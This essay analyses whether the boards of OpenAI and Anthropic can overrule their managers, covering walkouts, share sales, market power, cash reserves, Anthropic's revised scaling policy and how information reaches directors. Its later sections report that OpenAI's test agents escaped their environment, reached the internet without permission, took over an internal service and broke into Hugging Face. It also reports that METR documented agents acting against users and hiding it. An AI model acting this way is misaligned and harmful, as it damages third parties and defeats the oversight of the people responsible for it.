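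Anthropic's trust removes part of this bargaining, because management does not choose most of the directors. But the trustees might still hesitate to elect a director whom a very successful chief executive could not work with. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, is closer to the selection of directors because he sits on the Foundation's board.

### When a dismissal is worth the cost

A board that could make a dismissal last would still have to decide whether it was worth the damage. The following illustrative calculation shows why a larger company is not necessarily harder to constrain.

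Let *V* be the company's value and *s* the share of it that would leave with the chief executive and anyone who followed. The company then loses *s* × *V*. Let *H* be the harm that dismissal prevents at this company, and *r* the part of that harm that reappears because the same people carry on the same work at a rival. The public is spared only (1 − *r*) × *H*. If the directors give equal weight to a dollar of company value and a dollar of public harm, dismissal pays only if

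(1 − *r*) × *H* > *s* × *V*.

The table applies this to a company worth $86 billion, OpenAI's valuation in its planned 2023 share sale, and to one worth $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's expected valuation at listing. The figures for *s* and *r* are invented.

| Company | *V* | *s* | *r* | Harm prevented must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, and dependent on its leaders | $86 billion | 0.8 | 0.9 | $688 billion |
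| Large, and much less dependent | $1,500 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | about $214 billion |
| Large, and just as dependent | $1,500 billion | 0.8 | 0.9 | $12,000 billion |

At the small company, a dismissal destroys $68.8 billion of value and nine-tenths of the danger moves elsewhere, so the directors could justify it only if the harm at stake were worth eight times the company. The large company is less dependent. It loses more, $150 billion, but most of the reduction in danger lasts, so the directors can justify acting against a much smaller danger. If the large company were as dependent as the small one, almost no danger would be great enough to justify a dismissal.

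Growth raises *V*, but it may lower *s*. A company with thousands of engineers, long contracts and a familiar product relies less on a few people than a startup does. Growth may also lower *r*, if no rival has the computers and data to continue the work. More capable AI might reduce *s* further by doing the work of people who leave. If *r* stayed at 0.9, though, *s* would have to drop from 80% to under 5% to keep the larger company's threshold at $688 billion.

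*H* is an expected harm, so a 1% chance of a $70 trillion disaster counts as $700 billion and would barely justify dismissal at the small company. The directors might also reasonably give less weight to the company's loss. If OpenAI's engineers had moved to Microsoft, much of the value would have moved with them rather than being lost to the public, though OpenAI's investors would still have counted every dollar in full. A guardian who counted each lost dollar as ten cents would need to prevent only $68.8 billion of expected harm to justify dismissal at the small company.

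### How much would leave

OpenAI has survived many senior departures since 2023. Sutskever left in May 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence, which investors have valued at $32 billion, according to Calcalist. Murati left that September and started her own company. John Schulman, another co-founder, went to Anthropic, and Meta recruited several OpenAI researchers in 2025. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's valuation rose from $80 billion to $852 billion. If any one of these people had been worth a large share of the company, the loss should have been obvious.

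But they left one at a time, and mostly for different employers, so the company could fill each gap before the next one opened. In November 2023, the board faced losing nearly everyone in the same week to Microsoft, which had computers ready for them and said it would match their pay. Losing a team all at once can hurt a company much more than losing its members one by one, so a board can learn little from these later departures about *s* in a walkout.

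An earlier group departure is less reassuring. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. The immediate damage was limited, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two years later. But Anthropic became a competitor that investors now value more highly than OpenAI. A board that looked only at the next year's revenue would have put *s* close to zero and missed most of the eventual harm.

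Investors in Anthropic have had some warning that it depends on a few people. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei's reputation among the five most striking risks in the prospectus. Mowshowitz titles one part of his commentary on the filing "Anthropic Is Nothing Without Its People", echoing a slogan OpenAI's staff posted during the 2023 crisis. Such warnings are weak evidence about the size of *s*, because companies have a legal incentive to mention anything that might go wrong, and Anthropic's risk disclosures run to about 94 pages.

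Anthropic's ownership structure gives more specific grounds for concern. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, they would also have to worry about losing his sister and the five other founders who share control of the general vote and have their own followings among the staff. The founders might all stay, but the directors could not assume that the likely worst case was losing only Amodei.

### Pressure from share sales

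Employees have the most to lose from a board's decision when they are about to sell their shares. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman a few months before such a sale closed. If they had dismissed him after the sale, employees would already have been paid and would have had fewer shares at risk.

These sales have become much larger. According to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), OpenAI's employees sold $1.5 billion of stock in a 2024 offer and $6.6 billion in October 2025, at a $500 billion valuation. In 2026, OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion from current and former staff. By June, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion, according to the headline of Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026).

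OpenAI's $7 billion purchase came to less than 1% of the company's value, so it cannot have reduced employees' total exposure by much. 金融界 also reports that Anthropic's staff sold less stock in an offer earlier in 2026 than investors wanted to buy, possibly because employees expected a better price after the listing.

A promised share sale itself puts pressure on a board. Javier Avalos, who runs the private-market data firm Caplight, told The Information that companies come under pressure to let staff sell shares they have held for a long time. Once a company has announced a date and a price, a board that disrupts the sale takes money from employees who may already have decided how to spend it. 李 reports in *IPO前再套现* that OpenAI filed confidentially for its own listing in June 2026, so its employees may be waiting for a much bigger payday.

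When the company is the one buying employees' shares, though, its board has some control over the timing. It could complete a purchase before making a difficult decision, or make smaller purchases every few months so that each date matters less. A stock market listing eventually has the same effect, but companies usually prevent insiders from selling for some months after listing, so a newly listed company's employees may be especially sensitive to bad news.

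### Three safety researchers

OpenAI's staff do not all want what its investors want. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at the company, coined the term "pacing" for deliberately controlling the speed of AI development, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. A board that wanted to slow down would have some allies among the staff. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni.

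The dispute followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate, and Korbak was its technical contact. He later wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, though talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety above its near-term interests (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

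OpenAI rejects this. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, but it did not describe the breaches in detail. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company stated its position in an internal memo as well as in public. A company has to be able to enforce rules about confidential information, but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI did so fairly without knowing what the researchers shared.

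The researchers' response shows how little leverage they had. In November 2023, most of the company's employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft. In 2026, the three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argue that their abrupt dismissal has left former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure of the rules. Press reports that week described a letter and posts on social media, but no walkout.

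Three people have less bargaining power than 700, but the kind of work they do also matters. If the engineers who build a company's main product stop work, revenue falls within weeks. When the people who test it for rare dangers leave, the product may reach the market sooner, and any resulting harm may not appear for years. Staff leverage therefore tends to help a board that wants to launch and hinder one that wants to wait, even when many employees privately favour caution.

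Losing such people can also leave a cautious board less informed, an effect that *s* does not include. The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but it first has to learn of a reason to do so. Korbak had studied why it was becoming harder to monitor the reasoning of OpenAI's newest models, and Balesni worked on testing whether models behave as intended. If their colleagues now hesitate to report a problem or discuss it with an outside evaluator, the committee will keep its formal authority but have less information to act on. The researchers claim that this is already happening. An anonymous survey of the remaining safety staff, commissioned by the committee and not by management, would help test the claim.

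### Evidence that would settle the point

One board's defeat cannot show how much of a company's value depends on its leaders. Nobody knows how many of the employees who signed the 2023 letter would have gone to Microsoft. Signing let them put pressure on the board without giving anything up, while moving would have meant new managers, new contracts and perhaps months of lost work. Records of who signed, how many shares they held and whether they had planned to sell would at least help distinguish financial motives from loyalty. If new employees with few shares signed as readily as early ones with millions of dollars at stake, financial interest would look less important than *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests.

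Anthropic's listing provides another way to estimate *s*. When a listed company unexpectedly loses its chief executive, the change in its share price roughly shows how much investors thought that person was worth. If Anthropic's shares fell 5% on the news that Amodei was leaving for personal reasons, investors would be putting *s* at about 5% for him alone. That figure would be a minimum for a hostile dismissal, because investors would probably expect his colleagues to stay if he left for personal reasons.

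The most useful evidence would come from a dismissal that avoided the mistakes OpenAI's board made in 2023. The board would have a willing successor, tell staff its reasons on the first day, and act when no large share sale was pending. Boards of older companies have removed famous founders and kept them out, but none of those founders could offer nearly the whole staff new jobs within three days. If a well-prepared board at an AI company still had to reinstate its chief executive, poor preparation could not plausibly explain the reversal. If the dismissal lasted and most of the engineers still worked there six months later, that would suggest OpenAI's directors failed more because of bad timing and silence about their reasons than because of their company's success.

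## Whether investors, customers and market position weaken a board

Even if the engineers stay, a board may have to give way to investors who can stop funding the company or to customers who can buy from a rival. Growth can make the company less dependent on both. People disagree about whether this independence will benefit managers, which would weaken the board, or directors, which would strengthen it.

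### Two predictions

One prediction is that market power leaves managers answerable to nobody. Suppose a company's customers have nowhere else to go. Its managers rush out a product that fails in embarrassing ways, and the customers stay anyway. Revenue holds up, so the company doesn't have to raise money, and investors get no opportunity to demand changes. The directors see good results and have little reason to ask questions. If they later want to stop a plan, the managers have the cash to carry on, and no outsider has enough leverage to help the board.

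The opposite prediction is that money and a strong market position make it easier for a board to hold back a product. The same company's directors want to delay a release by six months, which will cost $6 billion in lost sales. With $4 billion in the bank, the company would have to raise money, and investors could refuse to provide it until the board released the product. With $60 billion, the company can pay for the delay itself. Its customers will wait because no rival sells anything as good, and its engineers have no better employer to join.

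Both predictions can be right about how the company treats outsiders. They differ only when the company's directors and managers disagree. Managers usually decide how to spend the money from day to day, while the board approves the budget and can dismiss managers. A large bank balance strengthens a board that uses those powers. But if the board cannot replace the chief executive, the money lets the chief executive ignore everyone else.

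### Companies shielded from takeover

The best-known evidence on managers who no longer fear outsiders comes from American takeover laws. In a hostile takeover, a bidder buys a company against its managers' wishes, often with borrowed money that it repays by selling some of the company's assets. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 states passed business combination laws, which barred a hostile bidder from selling the assets or merging with the company for three to five years unless the company's board had agreed in advance. Managers therefore had less reason to fear losing their jobs to a takeover.

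Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used these laws to find out what managers do when they feel safer. Each law covered every company incorporated in the state, wherever its factories were. Delaware's 1988 law, for example, protected a Delaware company that owned a factory in New York, but not a California company that owned one there. Both factories faced the same local economy, so any gap that opened between them afterwards probably came from the law. Bertrand and Mullainathan used records of individual plants to make such comparisons across American manufacturing. Simply comparing well-governed companies with badly governed ones would have been misleading, because they probably differ in other ways too.

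At the protected companies, production workers' wages rose by about 1% and white-collar wages by about 4%. The companies closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones, so their overall size hardly changed. Productivity fell, and return on capital fell by nearly 1%. Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that managers used their freedom to avoid difficult decisions, and perhaps to avoid conflict with their workers, more than to expand their companies.

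The leading AI developers are committing hundreds of billions of dollars to new computing power, so their managers do not seem to want a quiet life. Even if they did, the effect on safety would be uncertain, because managers who avoid hard decisions might launch fewer dangerous products but might also leave a dangerous one on sale.

The study measures efficiency, not harm to the public. It also cannot show whether a board can control its managers, because Bertrand and Mullainathan assume that boards are weak. They count the laws, which let directors refuse a takeover, as a gain for managers because managers have great influence over the board. Companies could also adopt their own takeover defences, so the laws may have affected some less than others.

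### Boards where competition is weak

Giroud and Mueller's *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* (2010) examined whether the same 30 laws did more damage where companies faced little competition. It measured competition with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of companies' market shares. Ten companies of equal size give a score of 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, and two give 2 × 0.5² = 0.5.

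Giroud and Mueller found that after the laws passed, companies in industries with little competition performed significantly worse operationally, and their wages, input costs and overheads rose. They found no significant effect in competitive industries. Share prices followed the same pattern when newspapers first reported the laws. Competition seems to have kept managers efficient even when takeovers no longer threatened them.

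This supports the first prediction on efficiency, because managers with market power and no fear of takeover did let costs rise. But the result may not carry over to safety. A wasteful company loses customers to rivals with lower prices, but a dangerous one loses them only if they notice the danger and care about it, and a cautious one may lose them by being late. An AI company in a fierce market might therefore need a strong board more than a protected company does, even though its board's refusals would cost the company more.

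### Do AI developers have market power?

Anthropic's growth could suggest that it has market power. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), published before the company released its accounts, put the share of revenue from businesses at 80% and counted more than 1,000 customers with contracts above $1 million a year. It also estimated that existing customers were spending at least 40% more than a year before, after accounting for customers who left.

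But customers can spend more with a supplier without depending on it. If a business splits its AI budget evenly between two developers and then doubles it, each will report that the customer's spending has doubled, but neither could safely raise its prices, because the customer already uses the other.

An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* described customers going back and forth between Anthropic and OpenAI, and thought Anthropic needed more of them to settle on one. Results from the third quarter of 2026 partly support this. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% to $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, after more than doubling in the previous quarter. He attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with those of OpenAI and others, though some people blame the season. A company with secure market power would not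 expect a few months of weaker products to slow its growth so much. Still, revenue growth of 45% in three months does not suggest that customers were leaving in large numbers.

The companies' positions have also changed quickly. OpenAI's reported revenue for all of 2025 was $13.07 billion. Anthropic took in almost as much, $11.6 billion, in the second quarter of 2026 alone. A board cannot assume that its company's lead will last through a long delay when a smaller rival can grow so fast.

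A price rise would test these companies' market power better than market shares would, because a company might have 60% of sales only while its model is the best. Morningstar puts Anthropic's margin at 44%, so a sale of $100 costs $56 to provide. If Anthropic raised its prices by 10%, it would make $54 on the same sale instead of $44. It could then lose up to 10 ÷ 54, or 18.5%, of its sales before its profit fell. If it lost less than that over a year or two, it would have some market power over its customers. Until a developer passes a test like this, the patient customers in the second prediction are mostly hypothetical.

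### Anthropic's money

A company without market power can still be independent of investors if it has enough cash. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus showed $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the November listing raised another $81.3 billion, a record. In the first half of the year, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used, and the company spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets.

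Anthropic nevertheless reported a loss of $80.7 billion for that half-year, and an operating loss of $1.26 billion for the first nine months. It could report both losses and still have positive cash flow, because accounts include costs that a company doesn't pay in cash. Suppose a company receives $100 from customers, spends $90 in cash and gives its staff shares worth $15. It has an operating loss of $5, but its bank balance has grown by $10.

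Convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares, account for most of the much larger figure. If a company borrows $10 billion this way and the shares it owes the lenders rise in value to $50 billion, its accounts may show a $40 billion loss even though it has paid out no cash. Tully reports that without such non-cash items, Anthropic had an adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion in the first half, or 10% of revenue. Paying staff in shares still makes it harder for a board to be cautious, because it gives employees a stake in the next launch, a point central to the superstakeholder argument.

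Anthropic's contracts for computing power leave it less independent than its bank balance suggests. Tully counts $630 billion in seven agreements, and Mowshowitz puts the total at about $800 billion. Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of Tully's total, so it must pay roughly $441 billion whether or not it uses the computers.

These fixed costs make any delay more expensive. Suppose the board's caution costs Anthropic 25% of its second-quarter revenue, or $2.9 billion. The company spent $5.6 billion on computing power that quarter. If it could cut that whole bill by 25% too, it would save $1.4 billion and end up $1.5 billion worse off. If 70% of the bill were fixed and it could cut only the remaining 30% by a quarter, it would save about $0.4 billion and end up almost $2.5 billion worse off.

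Ten such quarters would use about a fifth of the cash Anthropic had before the listing, so its board could afford a long delay to one important product. Pausing the whole business would be much harder. The company has signed contracts worth $441 billion, more than nine years of revenue at the second quarter's rate, and they make sense only if it keeps growing.

For now, investors have little leverage over Anthropic's board. They bought shares that cannot outvote the founders, and on the first day of trading they paid more than the IPO price. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed at just over $97 while American stock indexes were at seven-month lows. Investors might regain some leverage if Anthropic had to sell more shares after the price fell.

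### OpenAI's money

OpenAI depends much more on new funding. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarises OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the *Financial Times* verified. OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and lost $20.92 billion on operations, or $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. Nearly half of its costs were payments to Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders.

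In September 2026, OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it had expected. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), the company lowered its target to no more than $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and now expects to go public in the first half of 2027. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI had raised about $11 billion by early December.

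| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion, first half of 2026 | $13.07 billion, all of 2025 |
| Operating loss | $1.26 billion, first nine months of 2026 | $20.92 billion, all of 2025 |
| Latest fundraising | $81.3 billion from its listing | About $11 billion of a planned $20 billion |
| Stock market listing | November 2026 | Expected in the first half of 2027 |

Even the full $20 billion would not quite cover another operating loss as large as the one in 2025. If the Safety and Security Committee halted OpenAI's most important release while the company was still raising this money, investors who had not yet paid could wait or ask for a lower price without needing any votes. OpenAI's directors must ignore stockholders' returns when they decide a safety question, but the company cannot make anyone buy its shares.

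This shows only that investors have leverage over OpenAI. There is no sign that they have used it to get a particular model released. They may have objected to the price, the losses or the falling market for AI shares. They might even welcome a halt that prevented an expensive disaster. Still, if lack of money weakens boards, the effect is more likely to appear at OpenAI in early 2027 than at Anthropic.

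### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of capability at which a model would need stricter safeguards. It committed Anthropic to pausing development and release if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including filters meant to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, but changed what it promised for more capable models. For example, Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that protecting models from theft by a hostile state became a recommendation for the whole industry instead of something Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals.

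Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this had not yet happened. Anthropic was preparing for a conflict between safety and competition, so the change does not show that a rival had already forced Anthropic to make it.

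Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons for the change. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. Governments had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. Some safeguards that later models might need were probably beyond any single company, and Anthropic cited RAND's finding that the highest standard of security was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the future safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

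The old commitment was weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund note that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they accept that the old rule gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards.

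They first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that a pause would have attracted public and government attention, whereas a report that admits high risk while defending a release will not. The AI Safety Newsletter is harsher, placing the change in a trend of developers weakening their safety commitments as their profit incentive grows.

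Fear of falling behind explains the timing better than lack of money does, because Anthropic raised $30 billion that same month. If the second prediction were a complete explanation, so much new cash should have made the company's promise easier to keep. Cash does little to relieve the fear of falling behind, because a rich company can survive a year without a new model but cannot buy back its place among the leaders if rivals advance in that time.

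### The part played by the board and the trust

Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees it, propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. In February 2026, directors chosen by the trust were still a minority. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one board member publicly defended the new version as more flexible than binding the company in advance. If the other directors felt the same way, the board agreed with management rather than losing a dispute with it, and we can't tell from this episode what would have happened if the board had refused.

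Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and its reasons for releasing them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to release a model. The board and the trust normally receive the report only after those two have approved it.

The trust influences Anthropic mainly by choosing directors and giving advice, with one important exception. Anthropic may argue that releasing a dangerous model adds little to the danger because similar models are available from rivals anyway. If this argument plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. The trust can therefore say no itself in the situation where competition is most likely to override caution.

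Management could still limit the use of this veto. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so an employee may decide whether the argument about rivals was important enough to require the trust's approval. The board can also amend the rule without the trust's approval, as long as it consults the trust first. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 8, 2026.

The trust also gained a smaller power. It can require Anthropic to get an outside review, without the board's agreement, if it judges that the public version of a Risk Report leaves out too much. This applies only to reports covering models capable of greatly speeding up AI research, but for those models it could help with the shortage of information that Aghion and Tirole identify as a source of weakness.

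Williams and Freund suggest a simpler safeguard, requiring the board to approve any model above a certain level of capability before Anthropic releases it. Directors would then see the decision before customers began to rely on the product. Anthropic could adopt this rule easily, and it would apply no matter how anyone described the company's reasoning.

### The Pentagon's demand

In the same month, the Pentagon, a powerful customer, demanded that Anthropic remove its limits on military use of its models. Anthropic wanted to keep two of them, the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and Dario Amodei publicly refused to drop them.

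The government responded by treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk, a label that threatens a company's business with defence contractors as well as the Pentagon. The AI Safety Newsletter reports that no other AI company has faced equivalent sanctions. Several federal agencies have banned the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but the government does not consider it a supply chain risk.

Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon because the contract was worth up to $200 million, little more than 1% of the company's revenue in the first half of the year. The larger danger was that contractors and other cautious businesses would leave too. Instead, revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. It might have grown faster without the dispute, and in October the company's prospectus still listed the Pentagon as a risk.

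This supports part of the second prediction, since a company with many customers and plenty of cash held to a principle that one customer wanted it to abandon. A small company that relied on defence work might have given in or gone out of business. The refusal is much weaker evidence about the board, because it was Amodei's own position and the directors did not have to make him refuse.

Amodei's announcement doesn't show whether the board voted, whether the trust gave advice, or whether any director wanted to compromise. A disagreement between Amodei and the directors would have tested the board's power. If he had wanted to accept the Pentagon's terms and the directors had made him refuse, the board would have shown that it could constrain management under intense outside pressure. If the directors had wanted to compromise and he had refused anyway, they would have looked weak, even though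 many people would have admired the result.

Together, the two episodes suggest that the kind of outside pressure matters. Anthropic stood up to a customer whose business it could replace, but changed its policy because it feared rivals could take its place. In both cases the company's leaders appear to have done what they thought was right, so neither shows a board and its managers disagreeing.

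### Slowing down together

By late 2026, leading developers were saying they would slow down only if others did. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as accepting outside evaluators inside the company but making the other parts of a slowdown depend on the whole industry. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. In late November, OpenAI's leaders also called for limits that developers would agree on together.

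The earlier test for a dismissal also works for a delay. If *H* is the harm that a delay would prevent at one company, *r* the part of it that rivals would cause instead, and *C* the cost, a delay is worthwhile only if

(1 − *r*) × *H* > *C*.

Suppose the delay would prevent $40 billion of expected harm and cost the company $10 billion. If rivals would cause 90% of the harm anyway, the delay saves the public only $4 billion, so the directors should not order it. If the rivals delay too, that share, *r*, might drop to 10%, and the saving would be $36 billion. The cost would probably fall as well, since customers would have no newer product to switch to. A board that refused to delay alone could therefore consistently support a joint delay.

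But the same reasoning can justify almost anything if the directors cannot check *r*. Managers know more than directors about what rivals are building, and those who want to launch have a reason to describe rivals as close behind and careless. A modest exaggeration could change the board's decision. In this example, the delay would save the public $12 billion if *r* is 0.7, which makes it worth ordering, but only $8 billion if *r* is 0.8, which does not.

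Anthropic has tried to make some of this reasoning binding in its policy. It promises to delay as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It must then show that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and its own are worse.

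The first of these promises depends on market position in the way the second prediction expects, because Anthropic promises to wait when its lead is large enough to allow it. The second promise applies when every developer is careful. Neither covers the situation Anthropic seems to fear most, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. In that case, its board would have to choose caution without any promise to rely on.

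Whether the promises apply also depends on information that other companies keep secret, and Anthropic admits that it will often not know enough to tell. Outside evaluators who work at several companies could help if they reported to the boards as well as to management. A board could then compare its managers' account of a rival with one from evaluators who have no product to launch.

### Watching for a real disagreement

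Neither prediction can be tested while directors and managers want the same thing. Anthropic now has enough money for its board to refuse a major release, and its policy gives the board and the trust a formal occasion to do so. The company could publish how often managers asked the board or the trust to approve a release because rivals' models were just as dangerous, and how often either refused or required changes. If managers abandoned even one profitable release after a refusal, and the decision lasted while rivals caught up, the second prediction would be much better supported.

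OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will have the same formal authority before and after the listing, but the company may have far more cash afterwards. If the committee allowed a questionable release while money was short and halted a similar one a year later, the need for funding would be a likely explanation for the difference. Because the models and the committee's membership may also change, the minutes would have to show that members thought the two releases were about equally dangerous.

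A long lead over competitors would be the hardest test of the first prediction. Suppose Anthropic gets a year ahead, has cash to spare and still cannot show that its best model is safe. Its own policy would require a delay, and it could no longer cite competition as a reason to release the model. If the directors insisted on the delay and the managers released the model anyway, market power would have freed the managers from the board's control as well as from competitive pressure.

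## Whether more capable AI leaves the board behind

Directors can insist on a delay only if they know of a reason for one, and they learn about their company's AI systems mostly from the managers they oversee. More capable systems are harder to understand, and much of the danger now arises inside the company before anyone has proposed a release. More capable AI can also do the work of engineers who might have refused an order, reported it or resigned.

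A company could lose one of these checks and keep the other. Its directors might lose track of what the systems can do even if all its engineers stay, or they might be fully informed but unable to stop a chief executive who needs hardly anyone's help.

### How a warning reaches the directors

Evaluators test a new OpenAI model and give their results, including any warnings, to the Safety Advisory Group. This group of safety leaders from across the company recommends what management should do. Sam Altman or his delegate then decides on the release, and the Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision. Peters reports in *OpenAI independent safety board stop model releases* that when OpenAI made the committee independent in 2024, it planned for the company's leaders to brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee therefore hears about a decision from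 the people it might overrule.

Even honest people lose information when they pass it on. Suppose each of the three handoffs, from evaluators to the group, from the group to management and from management to the committee, has an 80% chance of conveying how serious a warning is. The committee will then understand how serious the warning is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of the time. If managers with a launch date to meet convey this only half the time, the figure drops to 32%.

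The start of this chain recently changed at OpenAI. In August 2026, the company dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to a machine-written summary, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). This may bring more people into safety work, but someone now has to combine findings from several teams.

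A bigger gap is that OpenAI's leaders brief the committee when they plan a major release, and some models never reach that stage. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) use "internal deployment" in *AI Behind Closed Doors* to mean making a system available only within the company that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed this way first, and some to remain internal permanently. A developer can use such a system to automate the work of its own researchers, whose labour is scarce and expensive, without showing competitors what it has. If directors look closely only at releases, they might never discuss the company's most capable model.

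Directors had public notice of the risk. In May 2026, METR published a review of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the review documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and some of the agents had tried to hide what they had done.

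Anthropic's chain is shorter, but directors usually come in later.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a release | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Which directors specialise in safety | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | The board's safety and risk committee |
| When directors see the assessment | At a briefing on a major release | Normally after the two officers have approved it |
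| Who else must agree | Nobody, but the committee can halt the release | The board and the trust, if the case for release depends heavily on rivals having similar models |

Anthropic's trustees are further from the work than its directors are. They receive the company's Risk Reports and can ask questions, but if an incident happened the week after a report, they might not learn of it until the next report months later, unless somebody told them sooner.

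### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission in late May. On June 27, a security alert led staff to the agents again, but the employees on call advised that the test could continue. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes several such warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

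On July 5, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and resumed testing on July 7. Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI linked the break-in to the agents on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it and 55 days after the sightings in late May.

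These warnings failed at the first step. Some employees saw what the agents were doing, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the messages between agents meant. Even if Altman had told the committee everything he knew, it might still have heard nothing useful. More candid managers would not have fixed this lack of understanding further down.

Another warning did reach top executives. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had emailed them months earlier, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees spoke anonymously, so outsiders cannot judge how specific their warning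 was. If the report is right, executives had information that directors would have wanted, and the release deadline gave them a reason not to dwell on it.

How a company classifies an incident also affects who hears about it. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that its models had resorted to unacceptable methods to solve hard tasks. A company might leave a faulty server to its security engineers but tell a committee of directors about a model that ignores its limits.

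The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The committee may still have had formal authority to demand better testing conditions, but because no launch was planned, it had no scheduled occasion to discuss them.

### What the directors knew

OpenAI's timeline of the incident gives the times of many events to the minute, but not when any director learned of them. The company says that its response teams reported regularly to executive leadership and that its repair work went through its safety governance processes, which include the Safety and Security Committee. It does not name any change that the committee required.

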